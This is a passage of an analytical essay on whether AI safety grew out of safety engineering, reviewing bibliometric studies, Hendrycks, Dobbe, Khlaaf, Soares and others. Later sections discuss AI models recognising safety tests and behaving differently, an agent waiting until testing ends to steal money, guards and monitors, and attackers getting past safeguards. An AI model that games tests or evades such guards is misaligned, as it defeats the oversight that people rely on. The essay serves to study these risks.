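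These arguments are about how people should define AI safety now. They would be just as good if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had founded the whole field. Kasirzadeh goes further, calling AI the "latest entrant" in a lineage that includes aviation and nuclear power and saying that treating it as an outlier is "ahistorical". But the history in the review covers the safety of aircraft, medicines and the internet, not the first AI safety researchers, so it doesn't settle whether AI safety grew out of safety engineering.

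### Other studies of the field

Several other researchers have since mapped AI safety research by counting papers, authors or events. None of the studies below measures how often AI safety researchers cite safety engineers.

*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 publications in Scopus that used the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI". Of these, 52 (8.55 percent) had the keyword "safety engineering". The paper presents its keywords as chosen by authors, but the list also contains "article" and "human", which look more like the database's own index terms. Even keywords that authors did choose can mislead, because Yampolskiy, the most prolific author in the collection, used the term "safety engineering" in his early work without drawing on the established discipline.

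The oldest publication the reviewers found is a 1995 paper by Rodd, which they credit with starting the study of AI safety. But they also report that only ten papers have cited it, and they found nothing else published before 2011, so it is a poor candidate for the origin of the field.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, analyses co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences and classes researchers as working on safety, ethics or both. About 83 percent of co-author links were between people in the same class. Safety engineering was not a class, and none of the conferences specialised in it, so the study could not have detected a connection between it and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship rather than citations partly because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, but *'AI Alignment'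 Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes their result as a finding about citations. That would make it look more relevant than it is to whether AI safety descends from safety engineering.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) also studied the split between AI safety and AI ethics. They filled one gap in their earlier review by adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which gave them 1,780 AI safety papers up to July 2025. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field, and 95.4 percent of papers across both fields counted as disengaged. They found that, compared with AI ethics, AI safety had mainly tried to anticipate risks from capabilities that AI systems may gain. That description is closer to the founders' concerns than the earlier emphasis on noise and outliers.

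*What holds AI safety together*, a study by social science PhD students at Columbia University, mapped the people who wrote 200 papers that the field regards as its canon. Many of the best-connected researchers had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The study grouped employers by sector, not discipline, so its data would not distinguish a former aircraft safety engineer from anyone else who came from industry.

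*A genealogy of AI safety*, which deals more with the field's origins, lists 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026. The earliest are mostly the founding of institutes such as Bostrom's and MIRI. Philosophical and mathematical work on foundations and strategy makes up 67 percent of events up to 2013, but only 6 percent from 2024 on. This fits the founding documents, but the first period has only nine events, and the list starts too late to include Rodd or Gordon.

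An older study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), did use citations, starting from a map that groups scientific papers by their citation links. Toner and Acharya found eight groups, with 15,197 papers in total, that contained a lot of work on robustness, interpretability or teaching machines what people want. The two most-cited papers on robustness, from 2014 and 2015, showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. This was a discovery about neural networks, which suggests that research on such attacks developed within machine learning. Toner and Acharya did not check whether the papers in their groups also cited safety engineers.

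### A citation study that would test descent

A direct test would start with two lists. One would contain AI safety papers from each year since the 1990s, including preprints, forum posts and studies of single applications. The other would contain safety engineering literature, such as standards, textbooks, SAFECOMP papers and the work of Leveson and her colleagues. The researchers should fix both lists before counting anything. They should also keep control theory, reliability and cybersecurity separate, so that citations to those fields aren't counted as links to safety engineering.

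They would then need a baseline, since machine-learning researchers in general may cite safety engineers now and then. Let *s* be the share of references in AI safety papers that go to safety engineering, and *b* the same share in other machine-learning papers from the same years and venues. The useful figure is the ratio:

R = s / b

Suppose 5 in every 1,000 references in AI safety papers are to works on safety engineering, compared with 1 in 1,000 in other machine learning papers. Then R, the ratio of the two rates, is 5, and AI safety has a special connection with safety engineering. If R is about 1, AI safety is no more connected to safety engineering than the rest of machine learning is.

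How R changes over time matters more than its overall value. R should be high in the earliest papers if AI safety descends from safety engineering, but it should start near 1 and rise if researchers borrowed from safety engineering later. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) maps clear boundaries between AI subfields in 2000–2009 and much denser citation links later, a change that a single total would hide.

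Influence can also be indirect. A researcher might cite Varshney without ever reading the safety literature that Varshney used. The study should therefore trace references back two or three steps, and do the same for philosophy, control theory and computer security to see which field has the strongest connection. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh could start with the papers they reached from their 11 seed papers.

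The researchers would also have to read a sample of the citations, because a paper can mention Leveson in passing without using her methods. The Columbia students gave up on citation analysis partly for this reason. The researchers could adapt the four-point scale that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used for safety and ethics, which runs from no mention of the other field to making it the central topic. They could also look up the early authors' previous publications and workplaces.

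The results should be reported separately for each part of AI safety. The founding documents suggest that R would be high from the start for AI in medicine and industrial plants, and close to 1 for early work on alignment. If early alignment papers also had a high R, the case against descent from safety engineering would be much weaker.

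## The case made by safety engineers and by AI researchers who borrow from them

AI researchers can learn from safety engineers even if their own field began elsewhere. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum post about AI that roughly matches or exceeds human ability, quotes a 2021 complaint by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. Achiam counts himself among those worried about human extinction, but he called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" such clever people had ever made.

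Some people who share his view recommend a few general principles of safe design. Others want AI developers to assess risk much as aircraft engineers do, and at least one doubts that a general-purpose AI system can be safe at all.

### Hendrycks's principles of safe design

Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) is a textbook with a long chapter on safety engineering. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and writes mainly about catastrophes, so his concerns differ from those of an engineer who certifies brakes. But he tells students that they can view AI safety as "a special case of safety engineering" that deals with catastrophes from AI.

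Hendrycks states this claim of membership more than he argues for it. He even warns against copying safety measures from aircraft or nuclear weapons, since every technology has its own risks. He takes more general ideas from safety engineers, and these better support the claim of usefulness. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), his earlier paper with Mantas Mazeika on threats to human survival, also draws on safety engineers' work, citing Leveson and a 1984 work on system safety in aircraft.

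Hendrycks borrows a way of breaking down risk:

risk = probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability

His example is a wet floor, where probability depends on how slippery the floor is, severity on how hard it is, exposure on how many people walk across it, and vulnerability on how easily their bones break. He offers this as a reminder that people can usually reduce a risk in several ways, not as exact mathematics. If an AI system might learn to game the target its designers set, they can try to set a better target, but they can also limit the system's power, watch for odd behaviour or depend on it less.

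For a similar reason, he dislikes talk of "solving the alignment problem", which suggests that the risk could fall to zero. He would rather aim for a negligible risk, such as less than a 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe per century.

He also lists eight principles of safe design. "Least privilege" means giving an AI system only the access it needs, which may not include the internet. "Separation of duties" might mean using several specialised systems so that none controls a whole process. A fail-safe could stop a system whenever its confidence in a decision drops too low.

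Such principles can backfire. One of the eight is that a system should grow stronger from its failures, and an AI system could do this by continuing to learn after its release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon posting racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. An engineer still has to work out how each principle would affect a particular system.

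### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks also teaches a measure of reliability that engineers call "nines". If *p* is the probability that a system gets a decision right, its number of nines is:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that is right 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine means a tenth as many mistakes. *Nines of Reliability*, a page on the book's website, compares two improvements of one percentage point. Going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.301, about 25 times as much.

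The measure is useful for AI agents, which may take many steps to finish a job. If an agent needs 1,000 steps, gets each one right with probability 0.999, and makes its errors independently, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | Nines | Chance that all 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 90% |
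| 99.999% | 5 | 99% |

Independence between errors is a strong assumption. If nearly all of an agent's errors come from one kind of job that it can't do, most jobs will go perfectly and a few will go wrong again and again.

The same problem affects layers of defence. Hendrycks suggests that each new layer may often remove about 90% of the remaining risk, which adds a nine of reliability. With three such layers, one harmful request in 1,000 would get through. But if a single trick defeats all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the second and third layers add no protection against it.

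Hendrycks states that nines measure only the probability of a mistake. A chess program and a self-driving car may both have three nines, but only the car's mistakes can kill someone.

### Dobbe's seven lessons

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues in a 2025 policy brief that AI researchers often forget this limit and treat the reliability of a model as if it were the safety of the system around it. His example is facial recognition. If a government wants to use it to persecute a minority, a more accurate system makes that minority less safe.

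Hendrycks would agree with Dobbe. He describes NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook the unfolding of its legs for a landing in 1999 and switched off the thrusters too early. The craft crashed even though every part did what its designers had intended. They differ more over what to do next, because Dobbe wants the study of whole systems to come first.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI.

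| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe recommends for AI |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system, including what people do with a model's output |
| Chains of events explain accidents poorly | Set limits on what machines, people and organisations may do, and decide who enforces them |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Write down what the controller must know and be able to do to keep the system safe |
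| Operators' errors come from their working environment | Give operators time, feedback and more than one way to recover |
| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include the software, and the companies that supply it, in the hazard analysis |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Use audits, investigations and incident reports to catch the drift |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Let people report problems without fear |

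Predictive policing shows why he wants to look beyond the model. Suppose a police force uses a model to predict where crimes will happen, and programmers adjust it until its predictions look fair. Officers may still patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily and so make more arrests there. If the programmers then retrain the model on those arrests, the bias returns, and they can't fix this by changing the model alone.

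Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. The officials had used a system that classified people by risk. In system safety, a controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a model of whatever it controls. Dobbe argues that the Dutch system used illegitimate data, had no safeguards and did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. He thinks its designers would have seen the need for a proper way to contest a decision if they had considered that harm.

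He may be right, but he was writing after the scandal, and a good administrative lawyer could have recommended an appeals process without any training in system safety. The case shows that a harm can lie outside the model, but not that engineers using Leveson's methods would have found it in time.

Dobbe himself says it would be naive to expect these strategies to apply straightforwardly to AI. AI systems are so flexible, and can fail in so many ways, that it is hard to write down what would keep one safe. He suggests that the attempt may at least show when not to use AI.

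### Accidents that technical categories leave out

Dobbe made part of this argument earlier with Deborah Raji, in a short 2020 workshop paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* examines how well three problems from the 2016 agenda of Amodei and colleagues describe real failures.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate safe exploration with two fatal car crashes. In one, in Florida in 2016, neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road. The car's cameras had not picked out the white trailer against a bright sky. AI researchers had already studied how to build machines that people can interrupt, and the driver could have interrupted this one. But investigators found that he had relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla's way of checking on drivers did not keep them engaged.

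In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe write that investigators declared the company's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. In a 2022 chapter, Dobbe more carefully reports that the investigators gave the operator's role as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing to the crash.

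Their example of a side effect is a lawsuit against Netflix for exposing private viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations. The harm came from a business decision, not from anything an AI agent did.

For scalable oversight, they describe an IBM Watson tool for advising cancer doctors. A Houston hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the tool relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and the project ended without doctors trusting the tool enough to use it on patients.

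Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice, test their ideas against real cases and consult the people a system affects. They base this on only three problems and four cases, and they call the paper an initial investigation. The cases also match the problems only loosely. By "safe exploration", Amodei and colleagues meant an agent trying out risky actions in order to learn, whereas the Uber car failed to identify a pedestrian. Still, the two crashes support a narrower point well, which is that anyone who examined only the model would have missed the drivers' inattention and the companies' failure to prevent it.

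### When AI is a reliability problem after all

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), two engineers at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that AI in safety-critical systems is often more a matter of reliability than of safety. Their conclusion sounds like the mistake Dobbe complains about.

They have in mind something like a chemical plant with a separate, conventional safety system that shuts it down in an emergency. Engineers add an AI controller but keep the old one, and they install a monitor to track the plant's state. In every cycle of the control loop, the monitor selects either the AI or the old controller to run the next cycle. If the AI behaves strangely, the old controller takes over. If that fails too, the safety system shuts down the plant, and the owners lose money but no one gets hurt. The AI can even keep learning, because nobody is relying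 on it for safety.

When a system has no separate safety system, engineers must show that the monitor will detect trouble in time, that the old controller can keep the system safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with that controller. Whether they can show this depends largely on how quickly things go wrong.

One reason for this approach is that testing alone can't show that an AI controller is safe enough. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tries, an engineer needs it to pass about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and for less than once in a million, about three million. Winther and Fredriksen cite 1993 research that had already ruled out relying on tests alone for software on which lives depend.

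They agree with Dobbe more than their wording suggests, because they too rely on the system around the model for safety. But they deliberately leave out how people interact with AI, which was a major factor in the Tesla and Uber crashes. Their approach also requires a safety function simple enough to work without AI. For cars, they propose radar with simple rules to avoid collisions and a cable under the road to keep each car in its lane. Few roads have such a cable, and they concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option for self-driving cars.

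Their approach is harder to apply to a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the chatbot has no temperature or pressure for a monitor to check and no older controller to take over the conversation.

### Khlaaf on alignment, failure rates and red teaming

In a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI researchers have borrowed the words of safety engineering without its methods. Her main example is alignment, which she classes as a requirement and not as safety. She reasons that engineers write requirements to satisfy people's needs, and that human values and intentions are such needs.

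Suppose Khlaaf's self-driving car has to turn right in 100 metres and the right-hand lane is busy. If its only task is to reach that lane, it could cut in front of a van and still give its passenger the turn they wanted. Engineers looking for hazards would notice the possible collision and add Khlaaf's limit of 2 metres per second squared on how hard the car may make other road users brake. The car could then make the van slow down only gently, at a rate that would take about seven seconds to stop it from 50 kilometres an hour.

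An alignment researcher could object that the passenger doesn't want to hit a van either, so a fully aligned car would hold back. Khlaaf replies that even a system with well-meant goals needs a risk assessment, because complex systems cause harm that nobody thought to rule out. That is a good reason not to treat alignment as sufficient for safety. She also claims that alignment is not part of safety at all, which is harder to defend. She defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm. A powerful AI system with the wrong goal seems to fit that definition, and correcting the goal would then remove the hazard. Nate Soares of MIRI also separated alignment from safety engineering, but he concluded that alignment needed its own research.

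Khlaaf's objection to FMEA, that it relies on measured rates of random breakdown, is stronger. If a valve sticks once in 10,000 hours, engineers can fit a second valve, and the two will rarely stick at the same time. But a second copy of a faulty program will contain the same mistake as the first. She still wants engineers to use FMEA on components, as part of a wider analysis of the system.

Others still apply hardware measures to AI. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose using failure rates and the mean time between failures, along with methods for studying human error and recovery. This is less odd than Khlaaf makes it sound, because anyone can give a model 10,000 questions and count the wrong answers. But the result, like Hendrycks's nines, depends on the questions, so it may be a poor guide to how often the model will fail in a hospital where people ask different ones.

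Khlaaf also thinks that AI developers misuse the term "red teaming". In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term to mean trying to make a model produce harmful output and then updating the model. Khlaaf would call this boundary testing or stress testing. She worries that customers who hear that a model has been red teamed may assume it has a kind of protection that nobody tested.

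She concedes that her proposal has serious limits. Engineers have to decide how much risk is tolerable, but no one can yet put numbers on the new and unpredictable ways in which AI systems fail. In her example of a language model that treats groups of people unfairly, she rates the likelihood as "occasional", which covers a hundredfold range from one in 1,000 to one in ten. She doesn't explain how she chose that band.

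The other limit is verification. Engineers gain confidence in ordinary software by analysing its code, proving properties of it and testing it thoroughly. Khlaaf accepts that these techniques do not carry over to learned behaviour, and that equivalents for AI are missing or unfinished. Safety engineers will therefore need help from people who study how models work internally, many of whom call themselves alignment researchers.

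### Assessing AI for a stated use

Khlaaf proposes assessing an AI system only for stated uses. She takes the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which a car is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise approve particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

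For AI, she describes a domain under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. Assessors look for hazards in each combination of entries under these headings. For example, suppose a clinic uses software to spot skin cancer. When considering "human health", "training data" and "race" together, the assessors might notice that the training pictures include too few patients with dark skin. The software could then misclassify such a patient's cancer as harmless. The assessors would grade the hazard, propose a remedy and grade the hazard again.

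This is much more specific than asking whether a model is safe, and it deals with the problem of choosing test questions, because the assessors know what the clinic will ask. It also takes a lot of work. Khlaaf's starting lists have 17 fields of application, eight groups of people and 19 protected characteristics. That gives 152 combinations for each field and 2,584 in total, not counting the other two headings.

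### "Safe general-purpose AI" and the International AI Safety Report

Dobbe's 2025 brief, a reply to the first full International AI Safety Report, goes furthest. 96 experts had published the report that January to summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI. According to Dobbe, its section on reducing risk starts by recommending system safety approaches, which it describes as using engineering and management to control hazards throughout a system's life, taking account of organisations and human factors. But he found no sign of these approaches in the executive summary, and most of the methods the report covers are technical.

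He also criticises its definitions. Its glossary describes a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, but not the user. The glossary defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. These definitions would place an inattentive driver outside the system and make a company's failure to supervise its drivers barely relevant to safety.

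Dobbe's deeper worry is what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but programmers face no such limit, so they keep adding functions until no one fully understands the result. When something goes wrong, it is easier to add another layer of software than to rethink the design. Leveson argues that the worst problems come when nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, since its developers sell it for almost any purpose and can't fully explain how it works.

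He concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but his argument doesn't quite support this. He holds, following Leveson, that no one can say whether software is safe without knowing how people will use it. By the same reasoning, no one can call it unsafe without knowing its use. The same model may be harmless when it writes birthday poems and dangerous when it runs a power station. So a claim that a model is safe for all uses has no clear meaning, which is still a problem for a company that makes such a claim. He gives milder practical advice, that where lives are at stake it will often make more sense to use something simpler that engineers can analyse.

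The brief also contains the best argument for counting AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. If safety belongs to whole systems, then people who study only models are not yet studying safety, and AI safety would have to be system safety. But a field can be essential to safety without being part of safety engineering. Aircraft engineers depend on metallurgists to explain why wings crack, and that doesn't make metallurgy a branch of safety engineering. An engineer who decides whether a hospital may use a neural network could depend in the same way on someone who studies the inside of the network.

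Since then, ideas from safety engineering have become more prominent. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* described developers combining safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release. This is defence in depth, one of Hendrycks's eight principles. The second full edition, published on 3 February 2026, also emphasises defence in depth, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the edition makes no specific policy recommendations. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the edition describes the frameworks' real-world effectiveness as uncertain, partly because outsiders had reviewed them so little.

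Dobbe wants more than layers of defence around a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026, comes closer to his position. It makes "system safety assessment" a research priority separate from the evaluation of systems.

### Can a developer limit a general-purpose model to stated uses?

Khlaaf's proposal works best for an organisation that uses a model for one job. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes can decide which staff may use the model, which records it may see and who checks the results. It can also forbid all other uses, and it has some power to enforce the rule.

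A developer that sells the same model to millions of people could publish a list of uses it has assessed, but it would then have to keep customers to the list. A car can use its sensors and maps to tell whether it is on a motorway, whereas a chatbot mostly has to work out what someone is doing from what they type. A question about a fatal dose might come from a nurse, a novelist or a poisoner, and any of them could claim to be a nurse.

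Enforcement would be hard, judging by existing safeguards. The November 2025 update reports that sophisticated attackers could get past them about half the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. Those safeguards mostly have to block a limited set of dangerous requests. Khlaaf's approach would require a developer to block everything it had *not* assessed, including harmless questions from people who have never read the list, so the developer would no longer be selling a general-purpose product.

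Models that anyone can download are even harder to limit, because the developer loses control of them on release. The update put the best of these less than a year behind the leading closed models.

As a middle course, developers could properly assess a few high-stakes uses, such as medicine or the control of industrial plants, and require business customers in those fields to stay within stated conditions. Everyone else could use the model without any claim that it was safe for a particular purpose. Hospitals and power companies would then have something like an aircraft's certificate, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home would gain little.

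An operational design domain would not cover every hazard either. It tells engineers where a system should work, but they still need a way to keep the system there. A car can hand control back to its driver or pull over, but a list of approved uses will not stop an AI agent that can reach other computers and has a reason to leave its domain. Developers may face that danger during testing, before they have any customers.

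## The objection that alignment has different aims and faces different difficulties

Whether an AI agent has a reason to leave its domain depends on its goals, and some alignment researchers doubt that safety engineers have the tools to deal with goals. Nate Soares of MIRI made an early version of this argument in 2015. Other objections concern safety engineering's methods. A capable system might behave well only in tests, its first serious failure might be too severe to recover from, and its safeguards might all fail at once.

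### Soares's rocket to the Moon

In MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, Soares imagines people who have built aircraft but have no calculus or celestial mechanics, and now want to land on the Moon. They need a rocket powerful enough to leave Earth, which corresponds to making AI more capable. They also need three other kinds of work, and Soares thinks people call the AI equivalents of all three "AI safety".

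| Kind of work | On the Moon mission | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | Materials with a margin for error, an escape system, life support | Software that people can inspect and that fails gracefully, security procedures, early warnings |
| Target selection | Choosing a landing site | Deciding what people should use a powerful AI system for |
| Alignment theory | Working out a path to the site | Working out how anyone could direct a powerful AI system at a chosen goal |

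These people can't reach the Moon by pointing the rocket at it, because the Moon moves and gravity bends the rocket's path. After years of trial and error, they might get into space and still not know how to steer there. Soares suggests they start with an easier question. If the Earth were perfectly round and had no air, how fast and at what angle would they have to fire a cannonball for it to stay in orbit?

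A rocket engineer might object that nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons. But the answer contains much of what the travellers are missing. They should fire the ball level with the ground, at a speed of

v = √(gR)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and R is the Earth's radius (about 6,370 kilometres). That comes to about 7.9 kilometres per second. At this speed, the ball falls towards the Earth exactly as fast as the ground curves away beneath it. People who can't work this out are not ready to plan a trip to the Moon, however good their rockets are.

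Soares thought that alignment researchers were still at the stage of asking what calculus is. One of MIRI's cannonball problems was logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. The best theories of rational choice assumed an agent that had worked out every consequence of its beliefs, which no real machine can do. For example, a chess program has all the rules but can't calculate whether White can always force a win. Soares worried that researchers with the wrong theory would mispredict how a system would behave, not that the system would break down over a problem like this.

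Soares also proposed a benchmark. Suppose researchers had an incredibly powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and a lot of money. If they could program it to reliably make as much diamond as possible, he thought they would have finished a large share of alignment research. He thought reliably steering a system towards any goal at all was harder than the further step of steering it towards a particular one.

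He still called safety engineering "indispensable", but he thought it was inseparable from the work of making AI more capable, just as aerospace engineers build failsafes as part of building the craft. He expected safety engineering to grow as AI matured. He wanted new research teams to work on alignment theory because far fewer people were working on it.

### Is steering a safety problem?

Soares was right that engineers can't leave safety until the end, as Leveson's figures on early design decisions suggest. But he went too far in saying that safety engineering is not a separate discipline. System safety has had its own specifications since 1962. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have both worked on critical systems for decades, also describe rules that give the people who verify such a system some independence from its developers (*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024).

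He also described the job of safety engineers too narrowly. A rocket that flies the wrong way could come down on a town, so launch sites have long had range safety officers who can destroy it in flight. They treat a steering error as a hazard like any other. But they need to know the rocket's intended path, which somebody has to calculate first. Alignment theory could supply this kind of knowledge for AI safety, much as metallurgy does for aircraft safety.

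Khlaaf classes alignment as a requirement and not as safety, a distinction much like Soares's. But while Soares expected safety engineering to get done and feared that alignment would not, Khlaaf fears that safety engineering will be neglected. Khlaaf thinks that confusing alignment with safety has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety".

Soares and Khlaaf may both have been right about their own time. Few people worked on alignment in 2015. By 2023, when Khlaaf's paper came out, AI companies routinely trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers and called this alignment. But this training is very different from the theory Soares had in mind, so Khlaaf's complaint about the companies doesn't show that the theory was getting enough attention.

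Another weakness of the rocket analogy is that theory was only part of getting to the Moon. According to *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy*, people also had to solve numerous other problems, many at least as hard as the mechanics.

### MIRI after 2015

In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said it had concluded that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It had started to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and had turned to communications and governance in 2023. Although Soares had remarked in 2015 that nobody would want to halt a space programme while waiting for a perfect theory of gravity, MIRI now considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

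One employee, speaking personally, gave a more mixed verdict in an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. The employee called the team working on the theory of agents a "slam dunk" and said many of its ideas had become basic to how others discuss agency. The employee also thought a big research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

A critic in the same discussion asked why MIRI's argument had barely changed even though AI had moved from hand-written programs to neural networks that learn. The employee replied that the argument depended on how powerful a system was and how precisely people could specify its goals, and that the method of building it had never been crucial. Soares had presented this generality as an advantage in 2015, because the research might apply to machines nobody had designed yet. For an engineer it is also a drawback,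 since an argument that applies to every design is of little help in improving a particular one.

MIRI's more recent work is mostly about policy. In 2026 its Technical Governance Team published research on how to catch illicit AI training during an international pause. Such work fits a category Soares named in 2015, when he listed "strategy research" as a fourth kind of safety work and compared it to advising a country in a space race.

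These changes don't refute his argument, because a theory can be necessary even if people fail to develop it, as calculus is for aiming a rocket. But they weaken his practical case for alignment theory, which was partly that it allowed "unambiguous progress".

MIRI's writing has meanwhile moved closer to engineering. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares alignment to launching space probes and running nuclear reactors. Its tenth chapter covers what makes an engineering problem hard and the hard problems people have faced before, according to the *Resources for Chapter 10* on the book's website. On this view, alignment is an engineering problem that engineers would have to solve under unusually bad conditions.

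### Systems that recognise a test

A capable AI system, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it is being tested. *AI safety mindset* compares the problem to computer security, where engineers must defend against intelligent opponents who look for any flaw. By 2026, leading models often suspected during safety tests that they were being tested, and some wrote this in their reasoning.

A model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, but a good score can't show whether it does. As explained earlier, 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tries. If a model recognised 2,700 of those tests and might have behaved differently because of it, the other 300 would show with the same confidence only that it fails less than about once in 100 tries, assuming they resemble real use. If it recognised all 3,000, the tests would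 provide no statistical evidence about its behaviour when it doesn't recognise a situation as a test.

More realistic tests would help, but Yudkowsky and Soares think only up to a point. In their online material, which a commenter reproduces under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone who is considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country and tests his character by first making him mock dictator of a town. This is a poor test because the townspeople can still beat Bob up or refuse him the job, so he has good reason to behave. Similarly, the behavior of an AI system that can't take over is little evidence of what a more powerful one would do.

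Safety engineers have encountered products that behave differently in tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. Researchers found the excess pollution in 2014 by putting instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The software couldn't adapt to this new method because it was only following a rule that people had written, but a capable AI system might adapt to new kinds of tests.

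A better reply is to rely less on tests. When engineers can't understand how a component works, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a simple and thoroughly checked device that keeps the system within safe limits, much like the monitor in Winther and Fredriksen's chemical plant. A guard on a reactor core needs only a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. A guard could block any payment that is over £5,000 or goes to an account not on an approved list. It would work equally well whether the agent had made a mistake or had waited until testing ended to steal the money, as long as the agent couldn't alter the guard or the list.

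This works when checking an action is much easier than choosing it, but no short list of measurements would show whether an agent had hidden a flaw in 100,000 lines of new software. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the traditional approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose models and threats to human survival. But they found that the AI companies and governments whose safety frameworks they examined in 2024 were not trying it. Those frameworks relied on weak evidence, such as red teaming, and on adjustments to the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". AI developers therefore depend mainly on testing, although this is the situation in which engineers of critical systems would trust it least.

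### When the first serious failure may be the last

Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed later aircraft. This method can't work if the first accident kills everyone. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's central passage on this problem, which describes a gap between the time before an AI system is able to kill everyone and the time after. According to the book, researchers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try."

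Adler, a former OpenAI employee, points out that even a failed space probe is easier to recover from than a failure of alignment. A space agency can lose hundreds of millions of dollars and several years when a Mars landing fails, but it can buy another attempt.

Safety engineers can reply that system safety began in missile programmes, where learning from accidents was too dangerous. Modern engineers also set targets that they could never check by trial and error. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failure rate below one in a billion per hour. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

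Nuclear engineers prepare for accidents they have never seen by defining *design basis events*, the worst events a plant must survive. These might include the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that could hit the reactor building. Engineers also draw fault trees, which break an accident down into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a dead battery. They may have data on those smaller failures even if the accident has never happened.

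Spaceflight engineers often divide a dangerous step into smaller ones. Two months before the first Moon landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew their lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and back. This tested nearly everything except the final descent, the landing and the take-off. AI developers could do something similar by making each new model only slightly more capable than the last and giving it new powers one at a time.

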